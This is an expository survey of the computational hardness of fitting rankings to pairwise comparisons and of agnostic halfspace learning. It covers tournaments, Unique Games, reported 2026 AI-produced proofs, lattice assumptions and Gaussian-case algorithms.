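Karp's reduction leaves most pairs of items uncompared, so it doesn't show whether the problem is still hard when every pair is compared. Jørgen Bang-Jensen and Carsten Thomassen conjectured in 1992 that it stays NP-hard in this case, where the comparisons form a tournament. The proof took until 2006, because a reduction to tournaments has to fill in all the missing comparisons without changing which ranking is best.

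Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman found a way to do this in 2005. They start with a hard set of comparisons on n items, at most one per pair, and replace every item with k copies. If i beats j in the original data, each copy of i beats each copy of j. If nobody compared i with j, a coin flip decides each of the k² pairs of copies. The copies of a single item are put in a fixed order, and each beats the ones after it.

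Every ranking violates about half of the coin flips, so the flips make little difference to how rankings compare. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all (nk)! rankings at once, shows that the number of violated flips stays within about (nk)^(3/2) of half for every ranking, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Each original comparison that a ranking has to violate adds k² violations. With k = n⁴ and n large enough, these violations outweigh the random variation, so the minimum number of violations in the tournament determines the minimum for the original data.

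Because this reduction uses randomness, it left open the possibility that tournaments were hard only in a weaker sense. Noga Alon removed the randomness in 2006 by using an explicit pattern of answers that is balanced in the same way. Vincent Conitzer published another proof that year, and Pierre Charbit, Stéphan Thomassé and Anders Yeo published a third in 2007. However, when the set of comparisons is complete, polynomial-time algorithms can approximate the minimum as closely as one likes.

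### Doing better than half

For comparisons in general, a simple approximation is to take any ranking and its reverse and keep whichever agrees with more of the comparisons. Each comparison agrees with exactly one of the two, so the better one satisfies at least half of the data. This method uses the comparisons only to choose between two rankings, yet for decades nobody found a polynomial-time algorithm that guaranteed a fixed fraction greater than 1/2 of the number the best ranking satisfies.

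Proving that no such algorithm exists was also difficult. Newman had shown that approximating the best ranking within a factor above 65/66 is NP-hard. Austrin, Manokaran and Wenner (2018), in *On the NP-Hardness of Approximating Ordering Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, lowered this to 14/15. They started from constraints of the form "z is not between x and y". A random ranking satisfies two thirds of these on average. They proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where some ranking satisfies nearly all the constraints from cases where no ranking satisfies noticeably more than two thirds.

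Comparisons can imitate such a constraint. Add two new items, a and b, and the six comparisons

z ≻ a, a ≻ x, a ≻ y, x ≻ b, y ≻ b, b ≻ z.

If z is above both x and y, placing a directly below z and b at the bottom satisfies all but b ≻ z. If z is below both, placing a at the top and b directly above z satisfies all but z ≻ a. But if the order is x, z, y, then z ≻ a and a ≻ x cannot both hold, and neither can y ≻ b and b ≻ z, so at least two of the six comparisons fail. The same happens with x and y exchanged. When nearly all the constraints can hold, the best ranking therefore satisfies about 5/6, or 15/18, of the comparisons. When only two thirds can hold, it satisfies about

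(2/3)·(5/6) + (1/3)·(4/6) = 14/18.

The ratio of the two is 14/15. This theorem concerns data in which even the best ranking violates a sixth of the comparisons, so it left open whether the problem is easier when the data are nearly consistent.

Guruswami, Manokaran and Raghavendra had already answered that question in 2008, on the assumption that the Unique Games Conjecture was true. For every constant γ > 0, they proved that under this assumption it is NP-hard to distinguish two kinds of data:

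- some ranking satisfies at least a 1 − γ share of the comparisons;
- no ranking satisfies more than a 1/2 + γ share.

It is hard to distinguish inputs where some ranking satisfies nearly all the comparisons from inputs where no ranking satisfies more than a 1/2 + γ share of them. An algorithm that could always find a ranking above that share when a nearly perfect one exists would distinguish these cases. So even if some ranking satisfies 99% of the comparisons, finding one that satisfies 51% is hard in the worst case.

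This also rules out approximating the minimum number of violations within any constant factor. Suppose an algorithm always found a ranking with at most 10 times the minimum number of violations, and let γ = 0.04. If the best ranking violates at most 4% of the comparisons, the algorithm's ranking violates at most 40%. In the other case, every ranking violates at least 46%, so the algorithm would distinguish the two cases. The same argument works for any other constant factor if γ is small enough.

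Guruswami, Håstad and colleagues (2011), in the extended version of *Beating the Random Ordering is Hard*, proved the same for every type of ordering constraint on a bounded number of items. Under the conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee noticeably more than a random ranking achieves. For example, a random ranking satisfies, on average, one third of constraints of the form "j is between i and k". They state the theorem for weighted comparisons, where a weight acts as the number of times a comparison is repeated.

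### Unique Games and rankings

A *Unique Game* consists of variables, a fixed list of R labels and constraints on pairs of variables. For each constraint, the label of one variable determines exactly one acceptable label for the other. The aim is to assign labels that satisfy as many constraints as possible. For example, the labels could be the numbers 0, 1 and 2, counted in a circle so that 2 + 1 = 0, and the constraints could be equations such as x − y = 1. The equations x − y = 1, y − z = 1 and z − x = 1 can all hold, because both sides add up to 0. If the last one is z − x = 0, the left-hand sides still add up to 0 but the right-hand sides add up to 2, so at most two of the three can hold.

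If all the constraints can hold at once, a solution is easy to find. One can choose a label for one variable, work out the labels it forces on the variables connected to it, and try the next label if this leads to a contradiction. A few wrong constraints make this method useless, because an error spreads to all the labels worked out from it. Subhash Khot's *Unique Games Conjecture*, proposed in 2002, states that for every δ > 0 there is a number of labels R for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies a 1 − δ share of the constraints from games in which none satisfies more than a δ share. The best-fitting ranking is likewise easy to find when the comparisons are consistent but hard to find when they are only nearly consistent.

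The reduction by Guruswami and colleagues turns a game into comparisons by replacing each variable with a block of items, one for each string of R numbers between 1 and m, where m is a large constant. Each position in the string corresponds to a label, and a ranking encodes label 3, for example, by sorting the block by the third number in each string. The comparisons between strings must be chosen so that rankings that sort by a single position satisfy nearly all of them, and rankings that depend only slightly on each position satisfy about half.

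The construction meets these seemingly conflicting requirements by making the winner's number and the loser's number, each taken by itself, equally likely to be any value from 1 to m. The winner's number is then usually a little smaller than the loser's but occasionally much larger, so the average difference is zero and the sum of the numbers carries no information. If the rare large differences didn't offset the common small ones, a ranking by the sum would be expected to do well too. A majority vote among the positions would identify the winner nearly every time, but its results form cycles, as with Condorcet's three voters, so no ranking can agree with all of them.

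The comparisons derive from a smaller graph that Charikar, Konstantin Makarychev and Yury Makarychev constructed. It has m items and no cycles, so one ranking satisfies every comparison. Its arrows connect items at all distances from each other, with weights roughly proportional to 1 divided by the distance, so comparisons between nearby items have as much total weight as those between distant ones. Suppose someone can sort the items only into t tiers, and a comparison within a tier counts as half satisfied. The tiers settle only the comparisons between distant items, and the share they satisfy exceeds 1/2 by at most about log t / log m. For a fixed number of tiers, this excess approaches zero as m grows.

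Guruswami and colleagues take a ranking of the strings in which no single position has much influence and cut it into t equal tiers. They show that few compared pairs fall into the same tier, so the tiers satisfy almost the same share of comparisons as the full ranking. Because the number of tiers is fixed, they can use techniques that Raghavendra had developed for constraints with a fixed number of possible values. They show that such tiers can satisfy no larger a share of comparisons on the strings than the best t tiers do on the small graph, where that share is about 1/2.

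To connect the blocks, the reduction compares strings from different blocks after rearranging their positions according to the game's constraints. Sorting the blocks by compatible labels then satisfies nearly all the comparisons between them, so a nearly perfect assignment of labels gives a nearly perfect ranking. Conversely, suppose that some ranking satisfies noticeably more than half of the comparisons. In many blocks, the ranking must then depend strongly on some position, meaning that changing the number in that position often moves a string into or out of a certain range of ranks. Each block has only a bounded number of such positions, and choosing one of them at random as the label for the block's variable satisfies more than a δ share of the game's constraints on average. If no assignment satisfies that many constraints, no ranking can do noticeably better than half.

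### The proof of October 2026

For 18 years the theorem on rankings depended on an unproven conjecture that not everyone believed. One reason for doubt, which Austrin and colleagues mention, is that Unique Games have *subexponential* algorithms, whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, many of them formalised in the proof checker Lean (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also formalised in Lean. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results, the proof gives a polynomial-time reduction to Unique Games from 3SAT, the standard NP-hard problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses each contain three terms. For any fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, the reduction turns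 satisfiable formulas into games in which some assignment satisfies at least a 1 − ε share of the constraints, and unsatisfiable formulas into games in which no assignment satisfies more than a δ share. The subexponential algorithms do not contradict this, because NP-hardness concerns only polynomial time.

Many earlier reductions in this area represent a label by a ranking or function that depends on a single position, like the blocks of strings above. The new proof uses a different code. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes the proof's central device as a nonlinear rule that reads a label from a point in a much larger space, together with a type of random noise that rarely changes the label when the encoding is honest. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, called it a "completely new bizarre code with a noise test" in her first impressions,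 quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026).

Combining the two reductions gives a reduction from 3SAT through Unique Games to comparisons, so the 2008 theorem no longer needs its extra assumption. It is NP-hard to find a ranking that satisfies more than a 1/2 + γ share of the comparisons, even when some ranking satisfies a 1 − γ share. The 14/15 bound is now a special case, and the same applies to the 2011 results on other ordering constraints.

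The proof strengthens hardness results for other problems in the same way. Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT* that, with this proof, their theorem on satisfying as many logical clauses as possible needs only the assumption that P ≠ NP. *Min-CSPs on Complete Instances III* (2026) contains a similar case that is closer to tournaments. It considers problems with a constraint on every group of variables of a given size, and shows that some types of constraint allow no constant-factor approximation. So although complete data guarantee a good approximation for comparisons, they do not do so for every kind of constraint.

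The release also contains a more direct route to part of the result on rankings. *Directed feedback vertex set* is the problem of finding the fewest points, instead of arrows, whose removal leaves a directed graph without cycles. An earlier paper by Guruswami and Lee, *Inapproximability of Feedback Vertex Set for Bounded Length Cycles*, gave about 1.36 as the largest approximation factor known to be NP-hard. Their *Simple Proof of Hardness of Feedback Vertex Set* (2016) ruled out every constant factor under the Unique Games Conjecture. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a proof that does not use Unique Games and shows that every constant factor is NP-hard.

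Karp's splitting of points carries this result over to rankings. It replaces each point v with two items, v₁ and v₂, and the comparison v₁ ≻ v₂, and it replaces each arrow from u to v with the comparison u₂ ≻ v₁. Because v₁ beats only v₂, removing v₁ ≻ v₂ instead of u₂ ≻ v₁ never restores a cycle. The smallest feedback arc set of the new graph is therefore the same size as the smallest feedback vertex set of the old one. An algorithm that approximated the smallest feedback arc set within some factor would approximate the smallest feedback vertex set within the same factor.

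A similar construction leads back from arrows to points. It replaces each arrow with a point and connects one such point to another if the first arrow ends where the second begins. The two problems are therefore equally hard to approximate, up to the change in the size of the graph. So no polynomial-time algorithm for ERM over rankings has a constant approximation factor unless P = NP, even if each pair appears at most once in the data. This argument does not cover the share of comparisons that a ranking satisfies, so the gap between 1 − γ and 1/2 + γ still relies on the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

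### What polynomial-time algorithms can still guarantee

Much better rankings are possible if the approximation factor may grow with the number of items, n. The main result is an algorithm that finds a ranking whose number of violated comparisons is at most on the order of log n · log log n times the minimum. Makarychev (2026), in *Approximation algorithms for satisfiable and nearly satisfiable ordering CSPs*, credits it to Paul Seymour and to Guy Even, Joseph Naor, Baruch Schieber and Madhu Sudan.

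The algorithm first allows comparisons to be partly removed. It assigns each comparison a number between 0 and 1 for how much of it is removed, and requires the numbers around every cycle to add up to at least 1. Minimising the total of these numbers is a linear program. For the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, assigning 1/3 to each comparison gives a total of 1, the same as removing one comparison completely. On larger graphs, the fractional minimum can be lower than the smallest number of whole comparisons that must be removed to break every cycle.

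The algorithm turns the fractions into a ranking by treating them as distances. It starts from one item and follows the arrows to collect all the items within a certain distance. It then removes the arrows that lead out of this group, so that no cycle can pass between the group and the rest, and repeats the procedure on both parts. A well-chosen distance can keep the number of removed arrows small relative to the sum of the fractions on the arrows inside the group. The total number of removed arrows stays within the stated factor of the fractional minimum, which is never higher than the true minimum.

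If the best ranking violates a share ε of the comparisons, this algorithm therefore satisfies at least a share of

1 − O(ε · log n · log log n),

where O(·) hides a constant factor. With natural logarithms, log n · log log n is about 13 for 1,000 items. If the best ranking violates 1% of the comparisons, the guarantee is then about 13% violations, multiplied by the hidden constant. For a billion items the product is about 63, and the guarantee is worse than the 50% that any ranking or its reverse achieves. There is thus no contradiction with the hardness theorem, which fixes ε and lets the number of items grow. Makarychev notes that the theorem leaves open what happens when ε shrinks as n increases. For the number of violations, the results above rule out every constant factor but leave a gap between constants and log n · log log n.

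Makarychev's own contribution concerns constraints on more than two items, such as a person's statement that one of several orders of four items is right. The method replaces each constraint with a weaker one, finds a ranking for the weaker constraints and then rearranges it using a carefully chosen random procedure. In one example, each constraint allows four orders, all of which place the second item before the fourth. Topological sorting can satisfy this weaker condition whenever the original constraints are consistent. The method then splits the ranking into two lists, with each item equally likely to go into either, keeps the order within each list and puts the second list after the first. The resulting ranking satisfies a quarter of the original constraints on average, compared with a sixth for a random ranking. For nearly consistent data, the method beats a random ranking for at least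 843 types of constraint on four items, as long as ε is small compared with 1/(log n · log log n).

Limiting who is compared with whom also makes the problem easier. Guruswami and colleagues collect several results, where the factor is the number of comparisons a ranking satisfies relative to the number the best ranking satisfies.

| Comparisons | Factor achieved in polynomial time |
|---|---|
| Any, on n items | 1/2 plus an amount on the order of 1/log n |
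| At most d per item | 1/2 plus an amount on the order of 1/√d |
| At most 3 per item | 8/9 |
| Arrows that can be drawn on paper without crossing | 1 (exact) |

The best ranking is therefore easier to approximate when the comparisons are sparse and spread evenly over the items, though finding it exactly remains NP-hard with three comparisons per item. The advantage over 1/2 shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, as long as the tournament remains incomplete.

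### From hard fitting to hard learning

These results concern the best ranking for a given data set. A learner has a slightly different task, because it receives random comparisons from a source and must do well on future ones. However, a proper learner that has to work for any source still cannot avoid the hard optimisation problem.

Suppose a proper agnostic learner could run in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ, where ε is the accuracy and δ the failure probability. It could then solve ERM on any data set of m comparisons, as follows.

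1. Use the data set itself as the source. Whenever the learner asks for an example, draw one of the m comparisons at random and put it back afterwards.
2. Set ε = 1/(2m) and δ = 1/2.
3. Return the ranking that the learner produces.

Under this source, the true error of a ranking equals its sample error on the data set. Sample errors are multiples of 1/m, so a ranking whose error is within 1/(2m) of the minimum must attain the minimum. In the running example, the source rolls a die to select one of the six comparisons, and ε is 1/12. With probability at least 1/2, the learner returns a ranking with an error below 3/12, which must be one of the three rankings that violate exactly one comparison.

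The procedure takes polynomial time because 1/ε is only 2m. Counting the comparisons that each returned ranking violates shows which ranking is best, so repeating the procedure and keeping the best one makes failure as unlikely as desired. A randomised polynomial-time algorithm would therefore solve an NP-hard problem, which most researchers consider as implausible as P = NP.

This argument alone rules out only very accurate learners. With 10,000 comparisons, for instance, ε is 0.00005, which is more precision than anyone needs. The theorem on nearly consistent data also rules out much less accurate learners. Suppose a learner has ε = 0.4, and let γ = 0.04. If some ranking has an error of at most 0.04 on the data set, the learner returns one with an error of at most 0.44. In the theorem's other case, every ranking has an error of at least 0.46. The learner's result would therefore show which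 case applies, which is NP-hard to determine.

The same calculation works for any fixed ε below 1/2, with a small enough γ. An accuracy of 1/2 requires no learning, because either a ranking or its reverse always has an error of at most 1/2. So no polynomial-time proper learner can give a worthwhile guarantee for every source, even when some ranking is known to be almost perfect.

This argument depends on requiring the learner to return a ranking. In the reduction from Unique Games, a majority vote among the positions predicts almost every comparison correctly, but its predictions are cyclic, so they don't help find a good ranking. The argument also depends on the source of the comparisons. The hard sources concentrate on particular pairs, whereas a source that draws all pairs with equal probability produces data that resemble a tournament.

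Rankings are halfspaces acting on difference vectors, so the hardness extends to fitting halfspaces. Sorting the items by a halfspace's weights gives a ranking with no more errors than the halfspace. This holds even if some weights are tied, because a weighted sum of zero counts as an error. The minimum number of errors is therefore the same for rankings and halfspaces, and finding or approximating it is equally hard for both.

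Each difference vector has just two non-zero entries, but it is NP-hard to find a homogeneous halfspace that classifies 51% of them correctly, even when one exists that classifies 99% correctly. Other proofs show that fitting general halfspaces is hard, and the ranking problem shows that fitting is hard even with simple features and no constant term.

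## Items described by features: how hard agnostic halfspace learning is

When comparisons conflict and each item has its own free score, the best-fitting ranking is hard to find. Scoring items by d features instead leaves far fewer possible rankings, which makes the search easier if d is small and fixed. But if d can grow, fitting weights to the comparisons is as hard as fitting a halfspace to any labelled data.

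### Every halfspace problem is a preference problem

Suppose the data are vectors x with labels +1 or −1, and the task is to find weights w for which the sign of w·x matches the label as often as possible. For each x, create one item with features x/2 and another with features −x/2. The difference between them is

x/2 − (−x/2) = x.

The first item wins if the label is +1, and the second wins otherwise. The weights w rank the winner higher exactly when the sign of w·x matches the label, so w makes as many errors on the comparisons as on the labels. For example, the vector (3, −1) with label −1 becomes the items (1.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, 0.5), and the second one wins.

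Halfspaces with a constant term b also fit this scheme. Adding a final coordinate of 1 to every x gives the items (x/2, 1/2) and (−x/2, −1/2), and the weight on the new feature is b. If features must lie between 0 and 1, we can shift and shrink them all, which only rescales the differences. If weights cannot be negative, as in the model of Ge and colleagues, we can add a copy of every feature with its sign reversed.

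Each item in this construction is compared only once, with its mirror image. Hardness results for halfspaces therefore carry over to learners that must handle any choice of pairs, but they don't automatically apply when both items in a pair are drawn at random from the same population.

### When the learner must return a halfspace

Finding the halfspace with the fewest errors is NP-hard. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2009) summarizes the hardness results for approximation. Edoardo Amaldi and Viggo Kann showed that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 261/262 of the best possible number of correct labels. Later proofs lowered this fraction to 415/418 and then to 84/85.

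In 2006 Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra and, independently, Vitaly Feldman, Parikshit Gopalan, Subhash Khot and Ashok Kumar Ponnuswami proved that, for any constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that is correct on a 1/2 + ε share of the examples, even when some halfspace is correct on a 1 − ε share. This lowered the hardness threshold to just above 1/2, the lowest possible value, because one of the two constant answers is always correct on at least half of the examples. Guruswami and Raghavendra's proof also works when every feature is 0 or 1, while the other proof needs real-valued features.

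These are the same shares as in the theorem on plain rankings, which depended on the Unique Games Conjecture until October 2026. The results on halfspaces have always depended only on P ≠ NP.

A *monomial* is a simpler rule than a general halfspace. It requires certain yes-or-no features to have particular values, such as "accurate, clear and not long". Every monomial is a halfspace, since one can give a point for each condition that holds and require the full total. Feldman and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that is correct on a 1/2 + ε share of the examples, even when some monomial is correct on a 1 − ε share. This theorem is stronger than the two from 2006 because the learner may return any halfspace.

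Their proof uses two classes of examples that a simple rule can tell apart but a weighted sum cannot. In a simplified version, each example consists of many independent groups of ten bits. In a positive example, exactly one randomly chosen bit in each group is on. In a negative example, the bits in each group are all off with probability 90% and all on with probability 10%. The rule "at least one bit in the first group is on" is correct for every positive example and for 90% of the negative ones. But each bit is on 10% of the time in both classes.

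A weighted sum spread over many groups approximately follows a bell curve, whose position and width depend only on the averages and correlations of the bits. Feldman and colleagues choose two classes in which these quantities match, along with all other moments up to the fourth. The sum then has almost the same distribution in both classes, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. A halfspace that puts most of its weight on a few groups can do better, but those groups then give a good solution to *Label Cover*, a relative of Unique Games in which several labels of one variable may be compatible with the same label of another. The NP-hardness of Label Cover does not depend on any conjecture. This construction uses an "or" rule instead of an "and", but exchanging yes and no turns one into the other.

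### When the learner may return anything

An improper learner has more freedom, so with a fixed list of items it can memorise the majority answer for each pair. But when items are described by features, new ones keep arriving, so the learner must predict answers for pairs that nobody has compared.

Proving that improper learning is hard requires a different kind of assumption. A proper learner fails if good halfspaces are hard to find, but an improper learner is only sure to fail if no efficient program can tell the labels from coin flips, even though a halfspace predicts them well. Because the examples are random, the problem used to generate them must be hard on average, whereas NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Tiegel (2023), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, cites evidence that P ≠ NP alone may not be enough to prove such results.

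Amit Daniely published the first strong result of this type in 2016. He assumed a variant of Uriel Feige's hypothesis that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably certify that random 3SAT formulas have no solution. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time learner of any kind can do noticeably better than guessing, even if some halfspace is almost always right.

Tiegel reaches the same conclusion from the hardness of lattice problems. A *lattice* is the set of all sums of whole-number multiples of some given vectors. The relevant problems ask for approximations to a lattice's shortest vectors, and many encryption schemes rely on these problems being hard. If they are hard in the worst case, no polynomial-time learner can achieve an error more than negligibly below 1/2. This holds even when the best halfspace's error tends to zero as the number of features d grows, provided it does so more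 slowly than any power of 1/d.

The problem becomes easy when the best halfspace has an error of about log d / d or lower. A sample of a few times d examples then has a probability of at least one over a fixed power of d of containing no example that contradicts that halfspace. The learner can draw many such samples, fit a halfspace to each with a linear program, and keep the one with the lowest error on fresh data.

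Tiegel's hard examples lie in thin parallel layers. All the positive examples lie near one set of evenly spaced planes, and the negative ones near planes halfway between them. Someone who knows the direction perpendicular to the layers can separate the classes with a polynomial whose sign changes from one layer to the next. This polynomial becomes a halfspace if the features include all products of the original coordinates up to a high enough degree. To someone who doesn't know the direction, the points are practically indistinguishable from an ordinary Gaussian cloud.

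### Gaussian items and homogeneous halfspaces

All these sources use carefully constructed features. The items of each pair can instead be chosen at random. If an item's features are independent normal variables with variance 1/2, the difference between two items has independent normal coordinates with variance 1. The pairs then cannot encode a hard problem, so any difficulty must come from the answers.

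Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, show that difficult answers exist. Let opt be the smallest error of any homogeneous halfspace. For any c > 0, they prove that no polynomial-time learner can always find a homogeneous halfspace with an error of at most

opt + 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c).

The proof assumes that a problem called *learning with errors* (LWE) is hard. In a small example, the secret vector is (2, 5) and we keep only remainders after division by 7. For the random vector (3, 1), the product with the secret is 2·3 + 5·1 = 11, which leaves a remainder of 4. Adding a small random error of 1 gives 5. The task is to decide whether the numbers in a long list of vector-number pairs were made this way or are completely random. Without the errors, solving a system of linear equations would reveal the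 secret.

Huang and Juba use a continuous version, in which x is Gaussian and the secret s is a vector of length 1. To get the number paired with x, they add a little noise to s·x and take the remainder after division by a small number T. They label x +1 if this remainder is at most T/2 and −1 otherwise. Without the noise, the labels would form parallel stripes of width T/2 that alternate between +1 and −1.

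The halfspace with weights s predicts +1 wherever s·x is positive. On that side, the nearest stripe is positive, the next is negative, and so on. The Gaussian density decreases with distance from the centre, so each positive stripe contains slightly more probability than the negative stripe behind it. The other side is its mirror image. The halfspace is therefore correct slightly more than half of the time. For small T and negligible noise, its accuracy is about

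1/2 + T/(4√(2π)),

or 52% for T = 0.2.

If the numbers are completely random, the labels are coin flips and every halfspace is correct exactly 50% of the time. For T = 0.2, a learner that always came within 0.01 of the best error would predict at least 51% of the striped labels correctly, which would distinguish them from coin flips. The hardness of LWE allows T to shrink only slightly faster than 1/√(log d), which gives the bound in the theorem. The same argument applies to improper learners, because no predictor beats 50% on coin flips.

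An earlier proof by Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues used two parallel halfspaces, at least one of which needed a non-zero constant, so it didn't cover preferences. The new labels work for preferences because swapping two items changes x to −x, which exchanges positive and negative stripes, reversing the answer. But the resulting preferences can contain cycles. For example, when T = 0.2, three items with scores 0, 0.08 and 0.16 in the direction s form a cycle. A lead of 0.08 falls in a positive stripe, so the second item beats the first and the third beats the second. A lead of 0.16 falls in a negative stripe, so the first beats the third.

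People's preferences are unlikely to reverse every time the lead grows by a fixed small amount. The best halfspace in this construction is also barely better than guessing, so the theorem doesn't show that nearly consistent answers are hard to fit when the items are Gaussian.

### Lattice assumptions and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The lattice assumptions could turn out to be false even if P ≠ NP. Huang and Juba assume that LWE in n dimensions cannot be solved in time 2 to the power n^(1−c) for any constant c > 0. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, comes closer to this limit by solving some versions of LWE in about 2^(n/ln ln n) steps. This does not contradict the assumption, because n/ln ln n is still greater than n^(1−c) for large n. Anthropic's recent quantum algorithms concern module lattices, which have additional structure. Ryan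 (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that these algorithms don't break lattice-based cryptography.

Anthropic and OpenAI both disproved a different assumption, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), in October 2026, as Cook (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. ETH held that 3SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. The disproof shows that for every ε > 0, an algorithm solves 3SAT in about 2^(εn) steps, ignoring polynomial factors. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed in November with an 18-page elementary proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

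None of the hardness results above depends on ETH. The results on proper learning and monomials assume P ≠ NP, Daniely's assumption concerns polynomial-time algorithms for random formulas, and the others assume that lattice problems are hard. However, a common inference from NP-hardness to exponential time did depend on ETH. For instance, *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (Tikhonov and Vasilyan, 2026) describes agnostic halfspace learning as NP-hard and "therefore believed" to need exponential time in the number of features. If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness rules out polynomial time, but it no longer gives a reason to expect fully exponential time.

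The new algorithms don't make halfspaces easier to fit in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The new algorithms also don't obviously threaten LWE. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026), a derivation that ChatGPT wrote with prompting from Nigel Smart, applies the same technique to structured versions of LWE. It reduces the exponent only by a factor on the order of the square root of a logarithm, far too little to contradict the LWE assumption.

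### Trying every ranking when there are few features

Each comparison divides the possible weight vectors into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. The dividing lines or planes all pass through the origin and cut the space of weights into cells. All weight vectors in a cell satisfy the same comparisons, so a learner can find the best fit by testing one vector from each cell.

With two features, m comparisons produce at most m lines and 2m cells. For the six comparisons in the running example and the accuracy and clarity features used earlier, the cells correspond to the eight rankings those features allow.

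| Weights (accuracy, clarity) | Ranking | Comparisons violated |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A, B, C, D | 1 |
| (1, 3) | B, A, D, C | 3 |
| (−1, 2) | B, D, A, C | 4 |
| (−1, 0) | D, B, C, A | 4 |
| (−1, −1) | D, C, B, A | 5 |
| (−1, −3) | C, D, A, B | 3 |
| (1, −2) | C, A, D, B | 2 |
| (1, 0) | A, C, B, D | 2 |

The rows follow the weight vector anticlockwise through a full turn. The best fit violates one comparison, the fewest any ranking can violate here. The other two rankings that violate only one comparison (B, C, A, D and C, A, B, D) do not occur because no weights on these features produce them.

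With two features, a computer can sort the lines by angle, count the violations once, and then update the total whenever the weight vector crosses a line, instead of recounting in every cell. This takes about m log m steps, so even a million comparisons are easy to handle.

With d features, the number of cells is at most

2·[C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, d−1)],

where C(m−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k of m−1 comparisons. For fixed d, this grows like m^(d−1), which is polynomial. For 10,000 comparisons, the limit is 20,000 cells with two features, about 100 million with three, and about 5 × 10³⁰ with ten. The NP-hardness results are compatible with this because they let the number of features grow.

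### Well-behaved items

When the pairs follow a Gaussian distribution, agnostic learning is possible in polynomial time for any fixed accuracy ε, even with many features. The standard method, which Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues introduced in 2005, is improper. It finds the polynomial p of some degree k that minimises the average of |p(x) − y|, where y is the label, then predicts +1 whenever p(x) exceeds a threshold t.

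The proof starts with the best halfspace. Its output differs from the label by 2 when it is wrong and by 0 when it is right, so its average loss is 2·opt. If some polynomial of degree k differs from that halfspace by at most ε on average, its loss is at most 2·opt + ε, and the fitted polynomial p does at least as well. If the threshold t is then chosen uniformly at random between −1 and 1, the prediction at x is wrong with probability at most half of |p(x) − y|. For example, if y = 1 and p(x) = 0.4, the prediction is wrong when t is above 0.4, which has probability 0.3. The average error over all thresholds is therefore at most opt + ε/2, and the best threshold does at least as well.

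For halfspaces, a polynomial degree on the order of 1/ε² is sufficient and necessary, as Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer (2026) recount in *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area*. The running time is then d^O(1/ε²), which is polynomial in d for fixed ε but impractical for high accuracy. If the hidden constant were 1, ε = 0.1 would require polynomials of degree 100, which have about 9 × 10⁵⁸ coefficients when there are 100 features.

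A polynomial's predictions can also be cyclic. Tikhonov and Vasilyan use the polynomial only as a guide to a genuine halfspace. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Fit a polynomial by minimising a version of the logistic loss, with a penalty that discourages it from varying in many directions.
2. Measure how strongly the polynomial changes in each direction, and keep only the directions in which it changes substantially.
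3. Search exhaustively among halfspaces whose weights lie in the remaining directions.

The third step works because the number of remaining directions depends on ε but not on d. The algorithm takes time d^O(1/ε²) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε^2.5), compared with d^O(1/ε⁴) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε⁶) for the best earlier proper learner. The improvement comes partly from replacing squared error, which needs polynomials of degree 1/ε⁴.

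The exponent 1/ε² is probably close to the best possible. Tiegel shows, again assuming lattice problems are hard, that even an improper learner needs an exponent of about 1/ε^(2−β) for any β > 0, up to a logarithmic factor. *Statistical-query* algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, have a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε²), where Ω(·) hides a constant factor as O(·) does.

Much faster algorithms exist if the learner's error is allowed to be a constant multiple of the best error. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (Racca, Sanyal and Singhal, 2026) compares the guarantees for Gaussian data.

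| Guaranteed error | Output | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| opt + ε | any predictor | d^O(1/ε²) |
| opt + ε | a halfspace | d^O(1/ε²) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε^2.5) |
| C·opt + ε, for a fixed constant C | a halfspace | polynomial in d and 1/ε |

The last row shows how much the choice of pairs matters: if the best weights contradict 1% of the answers, an efficient learner can find weights that contradict about C% when the pairs are Gaussian, but finding weights that agree with 51% is NP-hard when the pairs are arbitrary. Racca and colleagues also show that learners can achieve all three kinds of error guarantee with *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one person's answer can affect the result. Privacy does not increase the order of the sample size if the privacy requirement isn't too strict compared with ε.

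Real features are rarely Gaussian. *Smoothed* learning makes weaker assumptions about the items, and the learner's error only has to be close to that of the halfspace that does best after small random changes to the inputs. A halfspace that relies on tiny differences between items loses its accuracy under such changes, so the learner doesn't have to match it.

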